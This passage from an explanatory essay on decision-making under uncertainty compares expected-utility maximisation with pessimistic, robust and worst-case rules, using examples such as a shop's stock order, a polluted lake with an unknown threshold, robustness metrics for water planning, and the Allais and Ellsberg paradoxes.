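the minimum over weights q of [q₁f(x, Y₁) + … + qₙf(x, Yₙ) + D(q)/δ]

Here f is the profit, D(q) measures how far the weights are from those of plain averaging, and δ is positive. A larger δ reduces the penalty for moving the weights, so the rule is more pessimistic. The best-case version uses a negative δ and takes the maximum over the weights.

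For a small δ, the average result on new data is approximately

average result of the plain approach + cδ/(2n)

where c depends on the problem. If c is positive, a little pessimism raises the average result. If c is negative, a little optimism raises it. One of the two therefore always helps, unless c is exactly zero.

Pessimism can raise average value because plans vary from one set of records to another. When plans scatter around a smooth peak, they lose value on average in proportion to the variance of the scatter. If the value curve has constant curvature, the worst-case approach does better on average than the best-case approach when pessimism reduces this scatter, and worse when pessimism increases it.

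In one example, a shop buys each unit for 9 and sells it for 10, and unsold units are worthless. Demand is usually a little above 250, but on one day in ten it is below 250, sometimes far below. The best order is 250. With 30 records of demand, only about three are below 250, and they are spread over a wide range. An order based on the 30 records can easily be much too small but is rarely much too large, so an optimistic tilt helps by raising the order.

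Over 5,000 simulated sets of 30 records, the plain approach earned an average of 189 and the best optimistic tilt earned 193. Any pessimism reduced the average. (Given the stated demand, even an order of exactly 250 earns only about 191 on average, so at least the higher figure contains some simulation error.)

The shop would also have to work out which way to tilt. Gotoh and colleagues tried to estimate the direction by resampling the records. The estimate had the right sign 49% of the time with 15 records, which is no better than chance, and 88% of the time with 30.

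The possible gain is also small. Even with the best tilt, it shrinks with the square of the number of records, so doubling the records cuts it to about a quarter. In the same year, Lam proved that no method in a broad class, including both kinds of tilt, can beat plain averaging as the amount of data grows without limit.

A better argument for pessimism is that it makes the plan less sensitive to errors in the probabilities. For small tilts, this protection grows in proportion to δ, while the loss in average profit on the existing records grows with δ². A slightly pessimistic tilt therefore provides some protection while barely reducing average profit. An optimistic tilt makes the plan more fragile, even when it raises the average.

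*Solving Bayesian Risk Optimization via Nested Stochastic Gradient Estimation* (Cakmak, Wu and Zhou, 2020) applies the mean-variance rule, quantiles and the tail average to the chooser's uncertainty about the probabilities. This uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, so all three eventually recommend the same plans as plain averaging. For the tail average, the typical safety deduction is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so four times as many records halve it.

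Another way to limit errors is to split the records into batches, find the best plan for each batch and average the plans. In *Uses of Sub-sample Estimates to Reduce Errors in Stochastic Optimization Models*, Birge (2025) studied a simplified portfolio problem and found that the averaged plan could beat a single plan based on all the records.

In one of Birge's theoretical examples, a planner can set each of many activities anywhere between −1 and 1. None of them earns anything on average, and each unit of activity, in either direction, costs 1, so the best plan is to do nothing. If there are 1,000 activities with 12 records each, and the records have a standard deviation of 1, a plan based on all the records sets at least one activity to its limit 41% of the time. Averaging three plans, each based on four records per activity, reduces that chance to at most 9%.

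Averaging the plans avoids extreme positions here but creates many small unnecessary ones. The expected total unnecessary activity rises from about 0.5 units to more than 40, because four records are much more misleading than 12. Splitting the data makes more sense when the cost of a position rises steeply with its size.

### A lake with an unknown threshold

Long-term policies are harder to test because nobody can try several of them over the same century, so researchers compare criteria in simulated worlds. A common example is a town that earns money from activities that pollute a lake with phosphorus. Above a threshold that nobody knows exactly, the lake suddenly turns cloudy and may not recover.

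An early version of the lake problem showed that maximising expected utility can lead to periodic collapses of the lake. Uncertain Futures' *The Lake Problem* attributes this version to Peterson, Carpenter and Brock in 2003.

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, compared the strategy with the highest expected utility, a precautionary strategy and three kinds of robust strategy. The first kind gives up some performance under the best estimate to become less sensitive to errors in that estimate. The second is meant to give acceptable results over a wide range of futures, and the third keeps options open.

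ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), an exercise from a university course, gives the details of the model and reruns part of it. If X is the concentration of phosphorus and L is the town's pollution, then

next year's X = 0.2X + L + natural inflow (+ 0.25 if X has reached the threshold)

The natural inflow averages 0.1 a year. The extra 0.25 is phosphorus that a cloudy lake recycles. The town gains 1 from each unit of pollution and loses 10 for each cloudy year.

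The town believes the threshold is between 0.3 and 0.9, most likely around 0.8. The strategy with the highest expected utility starts with pollution of 0.31 a year and adjusts it as the town learns more. At that starting rate, the concentration settles at about (0.1 + 0.31)/0.8 = 0.51. If the town's beliefs are right, there is only about a 2% chance that the threshold is below this concentration.

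If the threshold is really 0.3, the lake turns cloudy before the town has learned enough to stop. Stopping all pollution then doesn't help, because recycling and natural inflow keep the average concentration at (0.1 + 0.25)/0.8 = 0.44, still above the threshold.

The exercise compares this strategy with a cautious one that starts with pollution of 0.01 and keeps a much larger safety margin. The table shows each strategy's total value over 100 years, with future years discounted at 3%.

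| True threshold | Highest expected utility | Cautious strategy | Regret from the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.3 | −311 | −17 | 293 |

If these were the only possible thresholds, the cautious strategy would have the higher expected value whenever the chance of the lower threshold exceeded about 2.6%. A town that fully trusts its estimate would put the chance far below that and choose the first strategy, but a town with slight doubts might choose the cautious one. The figures are approximate because the original results could not be fully reproduced in the exercise and some settings of the cautious strategy had to be guessed.

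All three robust approaches in Lempert and Collins led to similar strategies. McPhail and colleagues say the optimum and precautionary approaches gave similar results too, but Lempert and Collins's abstract says this only of the robust ones. Lempert and Collins conclude that robust strategies may be preferable when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough alternatives. The second condition matters because a town that can choose only between heavy pollution and almost none cannot gain a lot of protection for a small loss.

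A later study of the lake problem, *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem* (Singh, Reed and Keller, 2015), also found that the strategy with the highest expected utility performed much worse under deep uncertainty. But the lake problem favours caution, because the town loses far more by crossing the threshold than it can gain by approaching it.

### When robustness measures disagree

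A planner who decides to choose a robust plan still has to decide how to measure robustness. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, applied 11 measures to three water-management problems:

- 72 plans for Adelaide's water supply, in 125 possible futures
- 19 policies for releasing water from Lake Como in Italy, in 28 futures, judged separately on floods and irrigation
- 11 flood-protection plans for a hypothetical Dutch river, in 3,000 futures, judged separately on damage and deaths.

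The table shows how often two measures ranked a pair of plans in the same order, across all pairs of plans. It includes only some of the measures. "Average" gives every future equal weight.

| Measures compared | Adelaide supply | Como floods | Como irrigation | Dutch damage | Dutch deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average and worst case | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Average and largest regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
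| Worst case and largest regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Worst case and best case | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |
| Average and peakedness | 9% | 45% | 24% | 40% | 47% |

In four of the five columns, ranking plans by their average and by their worst case almost always gave the same result. This happens when one plan does better than another in nearly every future, because it then hardly matters which future is used to compare them.

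In Adelaide, many plans failed to meet demand in any year of their worst future. The worst-case measure gave all of these plans a score of zero, although their averages could still differ. Many of the disagreements between the two measures are therefore ties rather than reversals. For example, if 55 of the 72 plans scored zero, 58% of all pairs would be ties. A planner using the worst-case measure would have no basis for choosing among those plans, even if some worked well in most other futures.

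Peakedness conflicted with the average in all three problems because it measures the shape of a plan's results, not their level. A plan with uniformly poor results can have the same peakedness as one with uniformly good results, so peakedness alone is no use for choosing a plan.

McPhail and colleagues suggest matching the measure to the decision. If a city must not run out of water, the planner can count the futures in which supply meets demand. If the main worry is overspending on reservoirs or desalination plants that turn out to be unnecessary, regret is more suitable. The more serious a failure would be, the more weight the measure should give to bad futures. McPhail and colleagues left info-gap measures out of the comparison because they start from a single expected future, which Sniedovich also objected to.

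Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016), in *How robust is a robust policy?*, compared five measures of robustness on European energy policy and recommended using several. They found it especially useful to report a policy's average result and the spread of its results separately, because a planner can't tell from a combined score how much of one they are giving up for the other.

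## Whether the fault lies in maximising or in the model

Equal shares often beat the mean-variance rule because investors estimated expected returns badly, and the lake strategy with the highest expected utility failed when the town was wrong about the threshold. A defender of maximisation can argue that the inputs were at fault in both cases, so the chooser should correct the probabilities and utilities and keep the rule.

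### Why an honest maximiser expects no disappointment

The defence assumes a chooser whose probabilities allow for errors in their own estimates and whose utility covers everything they care about. Let D be all the information the chooser has, including every estimate, and let v(a) be the true value of plan a. The chooser scores each plan by

m(a) = E[v(a) | D]

which is its average true value given that information, and picks the plan with the highest score. D determines all the scores, so it also determines which plan wins. For any particular D, the winner is therefore a single known plan, and

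E[v(chosen) − m(chosen) | D] = 0

By the law of iterated expectations, averaging this over all the information the chooser might have received gives the overall average:

E[v(chosen) − m(chosen)] = 0

So the chosen plan is worth, on average, exactly what the chooser expected.

Suppose the farmer repeatedly chooses between two crops, with the same prior and standard errors as before. The higher raw estimate averages 8.3%, but the crop with that estimate returns 5.9% on average, which is also the average of its shrunken estimate.

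Mudd and colleagues simulated 10,000 experiments with a correct prior and found the same result for choosers who accept every option above a threshold. The errors in the shrunken estimates centred on zero, whatever the threshold.

The proof requires D to include everything that influenced the choice. Mudd and colleagues also simulated a company that launches a feature only if it does well on two measures, such as clicks and revenue, but corrects the revenue estimate using revenue data alone. When the effects on the two measures were strongly correlated, ordinary shrinkage reduced the revenue estimates too much.

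### Wald's theorem

Cautious rules also maximise something. Some maximise the worst outcome, others maximise the average of the worst outcomes, and a quantilizer maximises the average score under a cap on each option's probability.

Abraham Wald found a closer connection between undominated rules and expected utility. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. A rule is Bayesian if it gives the best average result for some prior. The three plans from the earlier worst-case example show how undominated and Bayesian rules are related.

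| Plan | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Average if state 1 has probability p | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 5 + 2p | between 1/2 and 2/3 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 − 4p | below 1/2 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 1 + 8p | above 2/3 |

No plan dominates another, and each is best for some value of p. Someone who maximises the average payoff and thinks p is 0.6 would also choose Plan 1, the worst-case choice.

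A plan 4 that pays 5.2 in state 1 and 5.8 in state 2 would have the highest minimum payoff of the four, so the worst-case criterion would pick it. But tossing a coin to choose between plans 1 and 2 gives higher average payoffs in both states, 5.5 and 6.5, so no value of p makes plan 4 the best. If the chooser can randomise, the worst-case criterion instead picks plan 1 with probability 2/3 and plan 2 with probability 1/3. This averages 6 in both states, which is the highest possible average when p is 1/2.

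*An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald, 1947) showed that, under fairly weak conditions, for any decision rule there is a Bayesian rule that does at least as well in every state. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) reviews when the connection between Bayesian and undominated rules holds. With finitely many states and finite losses, every undominated rule is Bayesian, and every Bayesian rule whose prior gives each state nonzero probability is undominated.

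With infinitely many states, an undominated rule need not be Bayesian. Under further conditions it is a limit of Bayesian rules, but such a limit can be dominated. Charles Stein found an example in the rule that uses raw estimates without adjustment. This rule is the limit of shrinkage as the prior widens, but when at least three quantities are estimated with normal errors, another rule has a lower total squared error on average, whatever the true values are.

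Wald's theorem doesn't specify which prior to use, so it gives a cautious chooser little reason to change. With a budget of uncertainty of Γ = 1, the farmer's worst-case plan was an even split with a guaranteed return of 6.5%. Suppose the farmer believes there is a 70% chance that the first crop returns 5% and the second 8%, and a 30% chance that they return 10% and 3%. Both crops then have an expected return of 6.5%, so every split, including the even one, maximises expected return.

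The theorem gives the farmer no reason to believe the 70% figure. *How to not do decision theory backwards* criticises people who start from an intuition about what to choose and then adopt whatever probabilities support it. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) saw Bayesian statistics as a natural development from the study of undominated rules, but acknowledged that this view was controversial.

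### What honest probabilities leave unchanged

Shrinkage lowered the farmer's two estimates to about 6.3% and 5.8% but kept their order. If x is the share in the first crop,

expected return = 5.8 + 0.53x

Using accurate probabilities corrects the overestimation but does not make the plan less extreme. The benefit of moving land to the first crop is only about a quarter of what it was, but it is still positive, so a risk-neutral farmer still plants only that crop.

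Shrinking the estimates does reduce the expected return lost by avoiding the extreme. On the raw estimates, an even split gives up 1 percentage point of expected return. After shrinkage it gives up only 0.26 points, and it reduces the standard deviation of the farmer's remaining uncertainty from 2.6 to 1.8 points.

Planting a single crop is a mistake only if the farmer cares about the spread of outcomes or has left something out. Suppose pests spread more easily when a crop covers more land, reducing its return by 2 points times its share of the land. The expected return is then

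5.8 + 0.53x − 2x² − 2(1 − x)²

which is highest at x = 0.57. A farmer who cares only about the average would now plant both crops. The farmer doesn't have to be sure about the pests, since a 10% chance of a problem ten times as large leads to the same split.

### Possibilities nobody listed

Critics reply that nobody can list everything that might matter. A farmer can set aside some probability for "something else", but must also guess how each plan would do if something else happened. If the unlisted event would harm every plan equally, including it makes no difference to the choice.

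Familiar plans may be less exposed to surprises. Suppose farms in the district have always split their land evenly, and the farmer thinks there is a 5% chance that growing a single crop has an unknown drawback that would lower its return by 10 points. This reduces the expected return of the single-crop plan by 0.5 points, more than its advantage of 0.26 points, so the farmer should split the land. If the chance is 2%, the reduction is only 0.2 points, and the farmer should still plant one crop. The farmer can't tell from past harvests which figure is right, because nobody in the district has tried the single-crop plan.

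The prior can also be a guess. If the true returns on crops had a standard deviation of 1 point instead of 3, the estimate of 10% should shrink to 5.2%, not 6.3%. *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* argues that Bayesian corrections don't solve the problem when people compare charities whose effects are highly uncertain and poorly understood.

A small error in a model matters much more when a strong search relies on that model. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* gives an example, recast here as a medical treatment. Suppose the benefit rises steadily to 100 at 99% of the maximum dose, then falls to zero at the full dose. An analyst with unlimited data on randomly chosen doses fits a straight line through zero. The line's typical error is less than 6, but a search for the best dose picks the full dose, where the line predicts a benefit of 99.5 and the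 true benefit is zero.

More data would give the same line. A worst-case rule that allows the slope to be 10% lower than estimated would also choose the full dose, so the fault here lies in the model, not in averaging. The paper found that three of the 53 studies that judged proposals by a model's predictions used robust optimisation, but this protected them only if the model's form was right.

A model can predict large false gains even when its form is right. In another of the paper's examples, an analyst studies where to settle refugees. Suppose that language skills determine how well people do, the town makes no difference, and nearly everyone in the data went to town B. The analyst can't tell whether language skills help everywhere or only in town B.

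Ridge regression, a common method that pulls uncertain effects towards zero, attributes half of the benefit to each explanation. The model then assigns people with weaker language skills to town A and predicts a gain that doesn't exist. Ridge regression is equivalent to using a normal prior centred on zero, so the prior causes the error. The proof that a maximiser expects no disappointment applies to the average over all the cases the prior allows, so it doesn't rule out a large disappointment in this one.

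The paper also simulated placing refugees in 43 American locations, with conditions set so that no policy could raise average employment. The usual evaluation method still showed gains of about 60%. Published studies of real placements had reported gains of 22–75% using similar methods. One of those research teams has since established gains with a method that doesn't rely on predicted outcomes.

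A defender of maximisation can always say afterwards that the analyst should have given some probability to a sudden drop at the full dose. That is correct, but it doesn't help an analyst who didn't think of the drop beforehand.

Some critics also object that people can't agree on a utility function. *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025) replies that anyone who can't define what counts as a good outcome shouldn't be evaluating decisions at all. Cautious rules have the same problem, because they also need a measure of how good each outcome is.

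### The price of giving up expected utility

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if maximising expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the axioms as completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Independence means that if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a chance of A to the same chance of B when both gambles otherwise lead to the same result. Maximising the expected value of a concave utility function satisfies this axiom, but rules based on quantiles or tail averages can violate it.

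For example, suppose a farmer judges plans by the average of the worst half of outcomes. There is a 50% chance that a buyer will guarantee the farmer a 10% return. Otherwise the farmer must choose between a safe crop that returns 5% and a risky crop that has a 60% chance of returning 10% and a 40% chance of returning nothing.

- Before hearing from the buyer, the farmer prefers to plan on the risky crop. The worst half of outcomes averages 6% with that plan and 5% with the safe crop.
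- If the buyer drops out, the farmer prefers the safe crop, because the worst half of the risky crop's outcomes now averages only 2%.

The farmer therefore abandons the plan, even though it allowed for the buyer's withdrawal. A farmer who maximises expected return would choose the risky crop both times. The encyclopedia cites a 1988 proof by Peter Hammond that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility must either be inconsistent over time or care about something other than consequences.

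In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) make the related objection that some theories of choice recommend against following their own advice. They start from a pattern of preferences that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people prefer £1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. No utility function fits both preferences.

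Suppose someone with these preferences has an 11% chance of being offered a choice between £1 million and a risky share. The share pays £5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. If the offer doesn't come, they get £1 million anyway. They have to leave instructions with a stockbroker.

Telling the broker to take the share is equivalent to choosing the lottery with a 1% chance of nothing, so this person tells the broker to take the safe £1 million. But they might prefer the share if they faced the offer themselves. Under their theory, it would then be right to tell the broker to take the £1 million but also right to choose the share once the offer came. If they would prefer the safe £1 million when facing the offer, the opposite conflict arises in the case where they get nothing unless the offer comes.

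A worst-case rule can have the same problem. Suppose a person will bet on Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. A coin toss decides which of two choices they face.

| Choice | Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | £10 | £0 | £0 |
| 1 | B | £1 | £11 | £1 |
| 2 | C | £11 | £1 | £11 |
| 2 | D | £0 | £10 | £10 |

A person following the rule picks the bet with the highest guaranteed average across all possible mixtures, which is A in the first choice and D in the second. Before the coin toss, a policy of choosing A and D is worth £5 on average, whatever the colour of the ball. A policy of choosing B and C is worth £6. A person who applies the rule to whole policies therefore rejects A and D, even though the rule selects those bets when each choice is made separately.

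Pettigrew and colleagues also examine a milder rule, which allows any plan that is best under at least one set of probabilities the chooser considers reasonable. This rule allows some policies that follow it, but it often rejects picking at random from the plans it allows. The chooser has to settle on one set of probabilities and use it for every choice.

They show that any violation of independence can produce this kind of conflict, but perhaps only if the person is uncertain in a particular way about which choices they will face. They have no general proof for more ordinary cases, but they tested one leading risk-sensitive theory on a range of them and found that it always recommended a slightly different degree of risk aversion from the one in use. Passing the test also proves little, since a theory that permitted every action would recommend itself.

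Nor does consistency protect anyone from a bad model. The analyst who recommended the full dose could have satisfied every axiom.

### Commitment, background risk and context

One way to avoid inconsistency is to make a plan at the start and stick to it, which is called resolute choice. The farmer would then grow the risky crop even after the buyer dropped out. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) accepts that resolute choosers can't judge each later decision in isolation, but argues that they still have practical ways to work out their plans. But the farmer would need the discipline to grow a crop that no longer looks best.

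Planning several choices together can also prevent missed opportunities. In Pettigrew (2025), *Choosing from a point of view*, one bookmaker charges £1 for a bet that pays £3 if a tennis player wins, and another charges £1 for a bet that pays £3 if she loses. Someone who applies the worst-case criterion to each bet separately refuses both, because either could lose £1. Considered together, the bets guarantee a gain of £1, so the same person would take both.

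*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) notes that the practical difference between expected utility and some risk-sensitive theories may be small once people account for the other risks in their lives. The farmer who judged plans by the average of their worst tenth of outcomes put about 58% of the budget into the first crop. If the farmer also has unrelated income with a standard deviation of 25% of the crop budget, applying the same rule to total income puts the whole budget into the first crop, because splitting the crops now removes very little of the total risk. Caution still matters for decisions that are large compared with everything else at stake.

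Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, defends a different departure from the standard axioms, in which a rational choice between two options can depend on what else is available. In his version of Pascal's wager, Blaise can't give a precise probability for the existence of any god, and values the outcomes as follows.

| | The god he worships exists | Another god exists | No god exists |
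|---|---|---|---|
| Religious life | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Secular life | −10 | −10 | 0 |

If there is only one faith to consider, a religious life is better whenever the probability that its god exists is above 5%. Blaise finds it plausible that the probability is that high, and leans towards religion. But suppose there are more than 20 equally plausible faiths, at most one of which is true. They can't all have a probability above 5%, and Blaise has no reason to favour any one of them.

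Choosing a faith at random doesn't help. With m faiths, the average value is −11 + 20/m if one of the gods exists, which is worse than the secular life's −10 when there are more than 20 faiths. If no god exists, a religious life is also worse. Nehring concludes that Blaise should choose a secular life, although religion might be a reasonable choice if only one faith were available. For Nehring, a plan's robustness depends on whether someone can justify choosing it from a particular list, so it can change when the list does.

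This argument only partly answers the earlier objection to minimax regret, in which adding plan C made the farmer switch from plan A to plan B. The extra faiths matter because they show that choosing any one of them would be arbitrary. We learn nothing comparable about plan A from plan C, so the objection still holds in the farmer's case.
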